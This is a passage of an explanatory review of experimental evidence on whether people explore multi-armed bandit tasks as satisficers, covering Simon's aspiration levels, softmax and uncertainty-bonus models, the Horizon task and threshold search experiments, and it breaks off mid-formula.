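# Do people explore bandit tasks as satisficers? The experimental evidence

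## What would a satisficer do in a bandit task?

In a bandit task, a person chooses repeatedly among options and can learn their payoffs only by choosing them. The options are called arms, after the lever on a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the standard form, described in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015), each arm has its own fixed distribution of payoffs, the chooser does not know the means, and the aim is to collect as much as possible over a given number of choices. The number of choices remaining is the horizon. In a restless bandit, the payoff distributions drift over time. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, for example, 258 people recruited online chose repeatedly between two face-down decks of aces and 2s after being told that the mix in each deck would change.

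Each choice in a bandit task yields both a payoff and information, but the arm with the highest expected payoff is often not the most informative one. Exploitation means choosing the arm that has paid best so far, and exploration means trying other arms to find out what they pay. Someone who only exploits may stick with a mediocre arm that happened to pay well early on, while someone who never stops exploring keeps giving up payoff for information they never use. Researchers usually score performance by regret, the payoff that a chooser can expect to lose by not taking the best arm every time.

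A satisficer keeps choosing an arm because it is good enough, and looks elsewhere when it is not. This differs from the two ways psychologists mostly explain human exploration. In directed exploration, people choose an option because they know less about it. In random exploration, they try apparently worse options because their choices are variable.

### Simon's proposal

The idea of satisficing goes back to Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economists of the time worked with an agent who knows the available options, ranks every outcome and computes the best choice. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed simpler procedures for a chooser with limited knowledge and computing power. The main simplification is to treat every payoff as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In his example, a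 man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, receives offers one at a time and takes the first that is high enough. Simon called the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

To the objection that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, Simon replied that the seller may never hold both offers at once, because he must accept or refuse one before he sees the next. Bandit tasks are only partly like this. All the arms stay available, so a person can leave one and return to it later. But their values never appear side by side, and finding out whether another arm is better takes at least one choice and usually many.

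Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a follow-up article (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*). He built that article around an imaginary organism whose only goal is to eat. According to *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, the organism roams in search of food when its energy is below a certain level and rests when its energy is above it. Whether it explores depends on its own needs, so a fed organism rests even if there is a richer patch of food elsewhere.

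In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. He called this a "vague principle" and left the formal version open, but he saw that a falling level guarantees that something eventually counts as satisfactory, while a rising level reduces the number of options that do. He also allowed that a person might respond to failure by considering more options instead of lowering the level, and that more persistent people rely more on this response. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) turns these ideas into five building blocks for an algorithm: options come up in sequence, an aspiration level sorts them, search stops at the first satisfactory one, and both the level and the maximum number of options searched adjust to how hard the search has been.

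### The simplest rule and its rivals

For bandit tasks one can strip the idea down much further. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, formulate a rule that they call policy satisficing. It needs a running average of what each arm has paid and a fixed aspiration level:

- If at least one arm has an average payoff at or above the aspiration level, choose the best such arm.
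- Otherwise, choose an arm at random.

Under this rule, a chooser still compares arms. If two arms they have tried are both good enough, they take the one with the higher average, whereas Simon's house seller takes the first satisfactory offer and stops. This difference affects what counts as evidence.

Most rival models have two parts, a learning rule that turns payoffs into estimated values and a choice rule that turns values into choices. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* reports 21 models built in this way. The commonest learning rule is the delta rule, which moves the value V of the chosen arm part of the way towards the payoff R just received:

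V(new) = V(old) + α × (R − V(old))

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, an arm valued at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a payoff of 1 and falls to 0.45 after a payoff of 0. With α = 1, the value is the last payoff. Recent payoffs count more than old ones, which is useful when the arms' payoffs drift, because a plain average would lag.

The commonest choice rule is softmax. For two arms, A and B, it gives

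P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The parameter β sets how strongly the arms' values affect choice. At β = 0 the chooser picks each arm with equal probability, and as β grows the chooser picks the higher-valued arm nearly every time. The choice probabilities depend on the two values only through their difference.

Win-stay lose-shift repeats a choice after a success and changes it after a failure, so it needs no stored values. It is related to satisficing. A chooser who keeps the current arm while it is good enough, and otherwise takes the other one, follows win-stay lose-shift exactly if the learning rate is 1 and the aspiration level is between 0 and 1. With these settings, one bad payoff is enough to make an arm unsatisfactory.

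### Two arms, three aspiration levels

Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.8, the other pays 1 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise pay nothing. A satisficer follows the simplest rule with an aspiration level of 0.5, happens to start on the 0.6 arm, and does not count an untried arm as satisfactory.

If the first choice pays, the average is 1, and the satisficer stays. The average then tends towards 0.6, which is still above 0.5, so the satisficer switches only if failures come to outnumber successes. For an arm that pays 60% of the time, the chance that this ever happens, counting from the first choice, is 0.4/0.6, or two in three. It tends to happen early: 40% of such satisficers fail on the first choice, and about half have dropped below the level by the third. The remaining third never try the other arm. They collect about 60 payoffs per 100 choices, when 80 were available.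 More experience does not help them, because their estimate of the 0.6 arm becomes more accurate but stays high enough to satisfy them.

A softmax chooser in the same position soon samples both arms instead. Suppose both values start at 0.5, with α = 0.1 and β = 5. After a first success on the 0.6 arm, that arm's value rises to 0.55, and the chance of choosing it again is only 56%. Once the values are close to the true 0.8 and 0.6, the chooser picks the better arm 73% of the time. It doesn't get trapped on the worse arm, but it continues to choose that arm about a quarter of the time.

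With the aspiration level raised to 0.7, the 0.6 arm's average may stay above it for a while after a lucky start, but it eventually falls below. The satisficer then chooses at random until the other arm's average is above 0.7. Only the 0.8 arm can stay above that level in the long run. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call a level between the average rewards of the two best arms an optimal aspiration level, because satisficing then amounts to optimizing, and they set it at the midpoint, (0.8 + 0.6)/2. Choosing that number requires rough knowledge of the arms' average rewards. They point out that the problem is still not trivial, because the chooser has to discover which arm is better.

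When the aspiration level is 0.9, the average reward from each arm drops below it before long, and the satisficer then chooses at random for the rest of the task.

| Chooser | Long-run behaviour | Expected payoff per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, level 0.5, never dislodged | Always the 0.6 arm | 60 |
| Satisficer, level 0.7 | Always the 0.8 arm | 80 |
| Satisficer, level 0.9 | Each arm half the time | 70 |
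| Win-stay lose-shift | The 0.8 arm on two choices in three | 73 |
| Softmax, β = 5, accurate values | The 0.8 arm on 73% of choices | 75 |

The satisficer's success depends almost entirely on the aspiration level. An impossible level does better here than a modest one that the worse arm meets. Simon's moving level would fix both problems. A satisficer who started at 0.9 would lower the level until the 0.8 arm met it, and one who found 0.5 easy to reach would raise it until the 0.6 arm fell short. *The pursuit of happiness* similarly found in simulations that a fixed aspiration level sometimes hurt the learner, which needed one that changed over its lifetime. But a satisficer whose level adjusts well ends up choosing the best arm, and so behaves much like someone who was looking for the best arm all along.

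### Predictions that experiments can test

The clearest difference is in how a person responds to the arms they are not choosing. Suppose someone values the current arm at 0.6, and their estimate of the other arm's value rises from 0.3 to 0.9. For a softmax chooser with β = 5, the chance of staying falls from 82% to 18%. Someone who stays as long as the current arm is worth at least 0.5 will still stay. Softmax is a compare-alternatives model, in which choice depends on the differences between the estimated values. In a compare-to-threshold model, such as the foraging model proposed in the card-deck study, the decision to stay depends only on the current option's value and a threshold. Compare-to-threshold models therefore predict that people will ignore the alternatives while the current option is good enough. Someone following the simplest satisficing rule would also ignore an arm they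 had never tried or one with a lower average, but would switch to an arm with a known average of 0.9.

Satisficers should also switch more when all the options are poor. If the reward probabilities of both arms drop by 0.5, to 0.3 and 0.1, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.5 goes from settling on an arm to choosing at random. A softmax chooser who has learned the values behaves as before, since the difference is still 0.2. This test is less clean during learning. If a softmax chooser starts out expecting 0.5 from every arm, each failure lowers the estimated value of the current arm below that of the other, and the chooser switches. People who begin a task with poor options and ordinary expectations will therefore switch often even if they have no aspiration level.

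A third test is to tell people that they need 50, 70 or 90 points, without changing the arms. A satisficer who adopts the target should explore more as it rises. The delta rule and softmax don't include a target, so those models predict no change unless someone adds a term for it. But a response to targets wouldn't prove that people are satisficing. If a bonus depends on reaching 70 points, a person may be maximizing the chance of getting the bonus. Artinger and colleagues note that maximizing the probability of reaching a threshold is computationally the same as maximizing a payoff function that is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, which is Simon's two-valued payoff.

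### How researchers fit and compare the models

Real choices are noisy. A strict satisficing rule gives zero probability to leaving an option that is good enough, so a person who does this even once contradicts the rule. Modellers therefore add noise. *Human orbitofrontal cortex signals decision outcomes to sensory cortex during behavioral adaptations* uses a version of win-stay lose-shift in which the person follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. With two options, the person then chooses against the rule with probability ε/2. Threshold models often use a smooth curve, so that staying becomes gradually more likely as the value of the current option rises past the threshold.

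Each model then gives a probability to every choice that a person made, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood. Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that maximise the likelihood. In practice, modellers add up the logarithms of the probabilities to get the log likelihood. A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 observed choices has a log likelihood of about −35.7, compared with about −69.3 for a coin-flipping model that gives each choice a probability of 0.5.

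A model with more parameters can nearly always reach a higher likelihood, so comparisons need a penalty. Two are standard, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n the number of choices and L the maximized likelihood. Lower scores are better on both measures. With 100 choices, an extra parameter adds 2 points to AIC and 4.6 to BIC. The BIC penalty grows with n, so BIC tends to favor simpler models. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a beginner's guide with code.

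The two criteria can disagree on the same data. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, asked 2,520 people to choose each night between a new restaurant and the best one they had tried. One question was whether people set different thresholds for two long-tailed distributions of restaurant quality. AIC favoured separate thresholds by 1.7, and BIC favoured a single shared threshold by 11.1. The criteria also rank only the models that researchers fit. *Neuronal activity in dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum* reports that, in an experiment with rats, a hybrid of value learning and win-stay lose-shift beat either model alone on both criteria. Comparing only the two pure models would not have shown this.

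### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Even when a threshold model wins such a comparison, concluding that people satisfice requires separate evidence for each of three claims: that people use a threshold, that the threshold is an aspiration, and that they do not aim at the maximum.

If a model that compares an arm with a threshold fits people's choices well, that is evidence that they use a threshold. Indifference to the alternatives is also evidence. Staying on a mediocre arm is weak evidence by itself, because perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its payoff, leads to the same behavior.

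The threshold in a fitted model is the value at which staying and leaving are equally likely, which may or may not be the player's aspiration. Christian and colleagues note that their fitted thresholds can lie above the highest possible rating, which only means that people went on exploring even at the top of the scale. Such a threshold can't be an aspiration, because people don't aspire to a rating that no restaurant can get. Even a threshold within the scale can be interpreted in more than one way. Simon observed that a psychologist would put the house seller's boundary at his aspiration level, while an economist would put it at the price that leaves him indifferent between selling and waiting. A bandit player might likewise leave an arm because it gives less than the task usually does, with no goal in mind. An experiment could test for an aspiration by changing the goal, keeping the payoffs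 the same, and checking whether the threshold moves.

The claim that people do not aim at the maximum is the hardest of the three to establish, because maximizing often produces a threshold too. Simon showed this in the appendix to the 1955 paper. A seller who knows how offers are distributed, and wants the highest expected price, should accept any offer above what he can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and he must sell by the fourth day. On the last day he has to take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on the third day he should accept anything above that. The same reasoning gives a threshold of $16,250 on the second day and about $16,950 on the first. This seller takes the first offer that meets his standard and lowers the standard as time runs out, as a satisficer would, but he is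 maximizing his expected price. Simon argued that real sellers rarely have the information for this calculation, and instead start high and adjust as offers come in.

The restaurant problem has the same structure. When quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the policy with the highest expected total is to try new places until one exceeds √n/(√n + 1), where n is the number of nights left, and then return there every night. This threshold is 0.75 with nine nights left and 0.5 on the last night. In the experiment, people's thresholds fell in a straight line rather than along the optimal curve, but their results were very close to optimal. Their use of thresholds does not suggest that they wanted less than the highest total they could get.

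Falling short of the maximum doesn't make someone a satisficer either. The softmax chooser in the worked example gives up five payoffs in every hundred, but it doesn't use a threshold for what counts as good enough. To show that people satisfice, an experimenter would want a task where the payoff-maximizing threshold can be computed and people's own thresholds are reliably lower. Even then, a low threshold might be the best policy for someone who finds searching tiring.

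## What is the evidence that people explore in directed and random ways?

A satisficing account has to explain people's choices better than the two accounts psychologists already have, random and directed exploration. Random exploration is easy to find, since people in bandit tasks often choose arms that look worse. Directed exploration was harder to detect, and early experiments gave conflicting results about whether people do it, partly because of how the tasks were designed. People mostly choose the arm that has paid best, so after twenty choices the arm they know least about is usually also the one that looks worst. If someone then picks that arm, the experimenter can't tell whether they want information or are just choosing erratically.

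Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* by controlling what people knew before their first free choice.

### The Horizon task

Each game in their Horizon task has two arms, drawn as slot machines, that pay between 1 and 100 points. An arm's payoffs vary around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two means differ by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points. The task fixes the player's first four choices. The player tries one arm once and the other three times in games with unequal information, and each arm twice in games with equal information. The player then chooses freely either once or six times, and knows in advance which, because the machines have an empty space for each remaining choice. All the payoffs so far stay on the screen.

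Wilson and colleagues based their main comparison on the first free choice. At that point, a player with one choice left (horizon 1) knows exactly as much about the arms as a player with six (horizon 6), but only the player with six can use what the next payoff reveals. A change in behavior between the two horizons is therefore a sign of exploration. The comparison also removes habits unrelated to exploring. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017) explains, some people approach or avoid ambiguous options whatever the horizon, and some are more variable than others, but these tendencies are already present at horizon 1.

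Directed exploration is then the extra preference, at the longer horizon, for the arm that the player has tried only once. Random exploration is the extra tendency to choose the arm with the lower mean in games with equal information, where neither arm has more to teach. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (2017) uses these two definitions as measures that need no model. Wilson and colleagues also fitted a version of softmax with a bonus for information:

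P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B + b × I)/σ))

R_A and R_B are the average payoffs the player has seen from each arm. I is 1 when A is the less known arm, −1 when it is the better known one and 0 when the player has seen both equally often. The bonus b is in points, so b = 8 means that a player is indifferent when the less known arm has averaged 8 points less. The decision noise σ sets how erratic the choices are. With σ = 5, a player takes an arm with a 10-point lead 88% of the time, and with σ = 10 only 73% of the time. (The full model has one more term, for a preference for the left or right side of the screen.)

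The participants were Princeton students, who each played 320 games. At horizon 6, they chose the less known arm half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. The information bonus was larger at horizon 6 than at horizon 1 for 25 of the 30 students in the analysis, and decision noise was higher for 28 of them. Both increases were significant (p < 0.0001). Decision noise also fell over the six free choices, as one would expect if people explore less when they have less time left to benefit.

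The students did not explore optimally. Their information bonus was larger than an optimal player's, and an optimal player has no decision noise in this task. But the right bonus is hard to calculate, and adding noise takes little computation. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026), adding the right amount of noise to the values of options can bring performance close to optimal.

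### Uncertainty bonuses and Thompson sampling

The information term in the Horizon model only indicates which arm the player has seen less of. Psychologists have also modeled people with two algorithms from computer science that treat uncertainty more precisely.

The upper confidence bound algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's estimated value and chooses the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws one value at random from the range that each arm might plausibly have and chooses the arm with the highest draw. When the chooser knows both arms well, the ranges are narrow and Thompson sampling nearly always chooses the better arm. When the ranges are wide, they overlap, and it often chooses the worse one. The effect of the uncertainty bonus therefore depends on the difference in uncertainty between the arms, while the randomness of Thompson sampling depends on their total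 uncertainty.

In 2018 the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman used this contrast to look for both strategies in people's choices. His task labels each of two arms as safe or risky. A safe arm pays the same amount every time, so one try reveals all there is to know about it, while a risky arm's payoffs vary around a mean. If one arm is risky and the other safe, an uncertainty bonus should shift choices toward the risky one. If both are risky, Thompson sampling should make choices less sensitive to the difference in value than if both are safe. To measure the two effects together, Gershman used a regression:

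P(choose arm 1) = Φ(w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V/TU)

V is the value of arm 1 minus that of arm 2. Relative uncertainty, RU, is the difference between the standard deviations of the two estimates, and total uncertainty, TU, is the square root of the sum of their variances. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 50% and a score of 1 into 84%. If w₂ and w₃ are both zero, choices depend only on V, as in softmax. A positive w₂ adds an uncertainty bonus, and a positive w₃ makes choices more variable as total uncertainty rises.

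To get V, RU and TU, the model needs a learning rule that keeps track of uncertainty. The usual one is the Kalman filter, which works like the delta rule except that the learning rate falls as the estimate becomes more certain. If s² is the variance of the current estimate, the learning rate is

α = s² / (s² + noise variance)

and after each payoff the variance shrinks to (1 − α) × s². Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, start every arm at a value of 0 with a variance of 100, and give risky arms a noise variance of 16.

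With these settings, suppose both arms are risky, arm A has averaged 6 points over three tries, and arm B has paid 4 points in its only try. B's learning rate was 100/116, or 0.86, so its value has risen from 0 to 3.45. Its variance has dropped from 100 to 13.8, a standard deviation of 3.71. Repeating these steps for A's three tries gives it a value of 5.70 and a standard deviation of 2.25.

A chooser who adds an uncertainty bonus of one standard deviation picks A, which totals 7.95 to B's 7.16. If the bonus is two standard deviations, the chooser picks B, which totals 10.88 to A's 10.20. Thompson sampling picks B about 30% of the time, because the draw from B's range is higher than the draw from A's that often.

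In this example, V is −2.25 (B minus A), RU is 1.46 and TU is 4.34. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, estimated that their participants gave a weight of 0.166 to V, 0.175 to RU and 0.005 to V/TU. With those weights, the three terms are −0.37, +0.26 and −0.003. They sum to about −0.12, which gives a 45% chance of choosing B. Without the RU term, which is the uncertainty bonus, the chance would be 35%.

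The third term makes almost no difference here, but this is because total uncertainty is fairly high. With two safe arms that the person has already tried, TU is close to zero and V/TU becomes very large. The same 2.25-point lead then makes the better arm a near certainty, at over 99%, compared with 65% for two risky arms when the bonus is left out. (The calculation uses Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras's noise variance for safe arms, 0.00001, which they chose because exactly zero causes numerical problems.)

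People's choices showed both effects. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras had 116 people play 30 games of ten choices each, and they chose the better arm 73% of the time. Their choices shifted toward the risky arm when only one arm was risky, and became less sensitive to value when both were. A model with the value difference alone had a BIC of 13,493. Adding relative uncertainty lowered it to 12,874, and adding V/TU as well lowered it to 12,689, so most of the improvement came from relative uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues repeated the task with 31 people in a brain scanner and again found the shift toward risky arms, but the change in sensitivity was not significant (p = 0.07). Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, studied 985 people in a related task with changing payoffs and concluded that they mixed directed exploration,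 random exploration and ordinary value-based choice.

Unlike the Horizon task, these experiments have the same number of choices in every game, which is a weakness because no condition makes information useless. Someone who enjoys gambling would also lean toward the arm marked "risky". A weaker response to value might not mean exploration either. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras point out that people might learn less well when both arms are risky, which is one reason they used fitted models as well as comparing conditions.

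The best evidence that directed and random exploration are separate processes comes from brain stimulation. In the 2017 frontopolar study, magnetic pulses to the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, affected directed exploration in the Horizon task but not random exploration. Tomov and colleagues' brain scans also suggest that the two are separate. Activity in a nearby region followed relative uncertainty, while activity in another part of the prefrontal cortex followed total uncertainty. However, they tested locations taken from an earlier study, and the result for the first region was not significant after they corrected for searching the whole brain.

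### Cheaper ways to explore

Tracking the value and uncertainty of every arm takes effort, which grows with the number of arms. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021) looked for two strategies that take less effort. Novelty seeking means preferring an arm that one has never tried, without working out how uncertain the others are. Value-free random choice means occasionally ignoring what one knows and picking any arm with equal probability. Softmax rarely chooses an arm that looks terrible, whereas value-free random choice is as likely to pick that arm as any other.

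In their task, people picked apples from three trees, and bigger apples were worth more. Each trial used three of four kinds of tree. Before the first pick, people saw three apples from one kind, one apple from a second kind that was about as good, one from a third kind that was clearly poor, and none from a fourth, novel kind. As in the Horizon task, people could then pick either once or six times, and the apples they had seen stayed on the screen.

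With six picks to come, people chose the novel tree more often on their first pick (p = 0.022). They also chose the poor tree more often, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The horizon explained 9% and 7% of the relevant variation in these two measures, but 51% for how much people already knew about the tree they picked. The best model that Dubois and colleagues fitted combined Thompson sampling with novelty seeking and value-free choice. It predicted 55% of the choices it had not been fitted to, compared with 33% for guessing. Once the models included those two additional strategies, a graded uncertainty bonus no longer improved the fit.

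Directed exploration can't be only a liking for new things, though this last result might suggest it is. People also explore this way in the Horizon task, where they have tried both arms at least once before their first free choice.

Value-free choice matters more for satisficing because it is what the simplest satisficer does when no arm reaches the aspiration level. Choosing a poor tree more often at the longer horizon could therefore reflect higher standards, but it could also reflect carelessness. Dubois and colleagues argue against carelessness because lapses of attention should not depend on the horizon, and because these choices were neither faster nor slower than others. Participants given propranolol, a drug that blocks receptors for noradrenaline, chose the poor tree less often and made more consistent choices when they saw the same trees again. The evidence for value-free choice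 as a deliberate strategy is modest, since the study had 59 people across three drug groups and the horizon effect was at the edge of significance.

### The same people in three tasks

If people have a characteristic tendency to seek information or to choose at random, they should show it again when they repeat a task and when they do other tasks. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested this with three bandit tasks: the Horizon task, a two-armed task analysed with Gershman's regression model, and a four-armed restless bandit with 200 choices. They recruited 357 people online, invited back the 236 who passed their checks, and ended up with 175 who completed two sessions six weeks apart.

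They estimated how strongly value and uncertainty influenced each person's choices. For the Horizon task, the estimate is the difference between the two horizons. The table gives the retest reliabilities, where 1 means that people kept exactly the same relative positions.

| Retest reliability | Horizon task | Two-armed task | Restless bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on value | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
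| Weight on uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These reliabilities are poor to moderate. The proportion of choices on which a person switched arms was more reliable in every task, at 0.56 to 0.69. Agreement between tasks was also weak. People's weights on uncertainty correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed task and the restless bandit, but only at 0.12 and 0.17 between those tasks and the Horizon task. One of the correlations for the weights on value was negative. Switching rates agreed better, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.49.

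Some of this is due to the measures. The Horizon task relies on differences between two noisy estimates, which are noisier than either estimate alone. In the two-armed task, the estimated weights on V and V/TU had a correlation of −0.79, so their effects were hard to separate. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* had replaced V with its sign in the last term of the regression, partly because this helped the model to converge. When Witte and colleagues simplified their models and pooled the three tasks, they found a stable tendency to follow value, with a correlation of 0.78 between sessions. A common factor for directed exploration appeared only in the second session.

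Low reliability makes it hard to compare individuals, but it doesn't show that the average effect isn't real. In the Horizon task, people gave more weight to information at the longer horizon in both sessions, though the effect of the horizon on their use of value disappeared in the second.

But Witte and colleagues found that people avoided the less known arm when they had one choice and stopped avoiding it when they had six. With six choices, their weight on information was slightly above zero in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people would give up about 8 points to try the less known arm. The two versions differ in several ways, including that Witte and colleagues used only 80 games and did not leave past payoffs on the screen, so people had to remember them.

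In the restless bandit, people avoided uncertain arms in both sessions, although simulations showed that seeking uncertainty would have greatly increased their earnings. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports more selective avoidance. People exploring a simulated environment to learn about it usually sampled the option they knew less about, but they turned to better-known options when their overall uncertainty was highest, perhaps to save effort.

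In the restless bandit, the negative weight on uncertainty could simply come from habit, because Witte and colleagues' choice rule has terms for value and uncertainty but none for perseveration. The longer a person leaves an arm alone, the more its payoff may have drifted, and the greater the model's uncertainty about it. Anyone who stays with the same arm for long stretches will therefore seem to avoid uncertainty. A satisficer who had found a good enough arm would also produce a negative weight.

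Directed exploration did not raise earnings in the Horizon task either. In Witte and colleagues' simulations, changing the weight on information made no difference to earnings. With the payoffs they used, trying the less known arm first at the longer horizon never changed which arm looked better. With payoffs from an earlier Horizon study, it did so in 12.5% of games, and about three quarters of those changes were for the better. The four forced choices are usually enough to show which arm is better. In Wilson and colleagues' version, the means and standard deviation imply that after one try of one arm and three of the other, the better arm already has the higher average in about 87% of games. Consistent with this, most of the language models that Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested in *CogBench* outscored people on the task while hardly exploring.

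So people in the Horizon task may be following a rule that is useful elsewhere, or may not care much about the difference in earnings. Witte and colleagues note that the best strategy usually earns at most a few cents more than a simple heuristic, and they leave open whether people use these elaborate exploration strategies.

### Could a satisficer produce the horizon effects?

A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level would make the same first free choice at both horizons, because the payoffs on the screen and the aspiration level are the same. The horizon effects rule out this kind of satisficing for most of the students Wilson and colleagues tested. The change in how much weight people gave to information, which appeared in both of Witte and colleagues' sessions, also counts against it.

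An obvious repair is to let the satisficer's level rise with the number of choices left. The best threshold in the restaurant problem also rises this way, so the change isn't arbitrary. Suppose the less known arm has averaged 52 points and the better known one 60. At horizon 1, a satisficer with a level of 55 takes the better known arm. If the level is 65 at horizon 6, neither arm is good enough, and a satisficer following the simplest rule chooses at random. The less known arm then gets half the choices although it is 8 points behind, as it did with the students.

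The resemblance ends when the averages differ. At horizon 6, this satisficer chooses the less known arm only half the time, whether that arm has averaged 60 and the other 52 or both have averaged 60. Raising the level makes its choices more random, but it remains indifferent when the averages are equal. In the experiment, people's indifference point moved by about 8 points, so they favored the less known arm when the averages were equal. A rising level can therefore explain random exploration in the Horizon task but not, by itself, directed exploration.

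A satisficer who decides whether to stay or leave does better. Suppose that people treat the arm from the last forced choice as their current one, keep it if it is good enough and otherwise switch. In a game with unequal information, three of the four forced choices are of the better known arm. If their order is random, that arm comes last in three games out of four, so people who leave the current arm usually switch to the less known one. As the horizon lengthens and the level they count as good enough rises, they will seem to seek information when they are only leaving. One could check this in games where the less known arm came last. There, a rising level should make people leave that arm more often, while an information bonus should still make them favor it.

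Alternatively, a satisficer might account for uncertainty and choose the arm more likely to have a mean above the aspiration level. In the worked example, arm A has a value of 5.70 and arm B has a lower, less certain value of 3.45. This rule selects A for aspiration levels up to about 9 and B for higher ones. A high aspiration level favors the less known arm because only an arm with a wide range of possible values has much chance of meeting it. This gives directed exploration at long horizons. When people know both arms equally well, however, the rule always selects the one with the higher average, so random exploration would need a separate source of noise.

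| Rule | Worse-looking arm chosen more at horizon 6 (equal information) | Less known arm favored more at horizon 6 when averages are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | No | No |
| Rising level, random choice if neither arm meets it | Yes | No |
| Rising level, leave the last arm if it falls short | Yes, if the level starts between the two arms | Yes, if the better known arm came last |
| Rising level, choose the arm likelier to meet it | No | Yes |
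| People, in Wilson and colleagues' experiment | Yes | Yes |

How much the Horizon task counts against the simpler satisficers depends on which experiment one trusts. The main obstacle for them is that people favored the less known arm when both looked equally good, but this finding comes from 30 students who could see every payoff. Witte and colleagues' participants had no clear preference for that arm at the longer horizon. In the second session, the horizon also had no detectable effect on how strongly value counted, although the estimate was imprecise. This is some evidence against the explanation that participants disliked unfamiliar arms but a rising aspiration level made them choose at random more often, because more random choice would have weakened the influence of value as well as that of the dislike.

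The existing design could also test the rule that picks the arm more likely to meet the player's level. Wilson and colleagues set the mean of one arm at either 40 or 60 points. If a player's level is 55, both arms will often fall short in the games around 40, and the player should favor the less known arm. In the games around 60, both arms will often be good enough, and the player should favor the better known arm, which is safer. A fixed information bonus of 8 points, by contrast, would have the same effect in both kinds of game.

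## Do people stop searching once the best option so far is good enough?

It is hard to tell why someone leaves an arm in a bandit task. They may have high standards, or bad luck may have made the arm look worse than it is. Some experiments avoid this problem by letting people learn an option's exact reward from one look. On each turn, a person either takes the best option found so far or draws a new one. A satisficer should stop drawing as soon as the best option so far is good enough.

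Sang, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Threshold Rules Solve Explore/Exploit Trade-offs in a Resource Accumulation Search Task*, gave 191 students at Indiana University a card game of this kind. Each game had 20 turns and a deck of face-down cards with values from 1 to 99, all equally likely. On each turn, a student either turned over a new card or clicked on one already on the table, and received that card's value in points. Cards never changed value or ran out. The students knew the number of turns and the range of values, and the experimenters asked them to collect as many points as possible. Each student played 30 games and, after each one, saw how many points the best policy would have earned.

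### A maximizer uses a threshold too

A player earns the most points on average by drawing until the best card on the table exceeds a threshold, and then taking that card on every remaining turn. The threshold falls as the game goes on.

A simplified example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose new payoffs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the player can take the best payoff so far, r, as often as they like. With T choices left, taking r every time gives T × r. The player could instead draw once more, then take the better of r and the new payoff for the other T − 1 choices.

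The draw itself gives 0.5 on average. With probability r, the new payoff is below r and the player keeps r. With probability 1 − r, it is above r, and its average is then (1 + r)/2. The better of the two is therefore worth r² + (1 − r²)/2 on average, or (1 + r²)/2. The player is indifferent between stopping and drawing when

T × r = 0.5 + (T − 1) × (1 + r²)/2

With T choices left, the equation gives r = √T/(√T + 1), which is the threshold in the restaurant problem. This is 0.50 with one choice left, 0.586 with two and 0.634 with three. Looking one draw ahead is enough because the threshold falls as choices run out, so a payoff worth keeping now will still be worth keeping on the next turn.

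A player who draws gives up the difference between r and an average payoff on that choice only. If the draw turns up something better, the player benefits on every later choice. So the more choices they have left, the better r must be before they stop.

Like the house seller who maximizes his expected price, this player could be mistaken for a satisficer. Evidence of satisficing therefore has to come from how the player's threshold differs from a maximizer's. It might be lower, change differently during the game, or stay the same however many choices are left.

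### What the students' choices looked like

Sang and colleagues fitted several rules to each student's choices. In the threshold rules, the chance of drawing a new card depends on how far the best card on the table is from the threshold:

P(draw) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(threshold − best card)))

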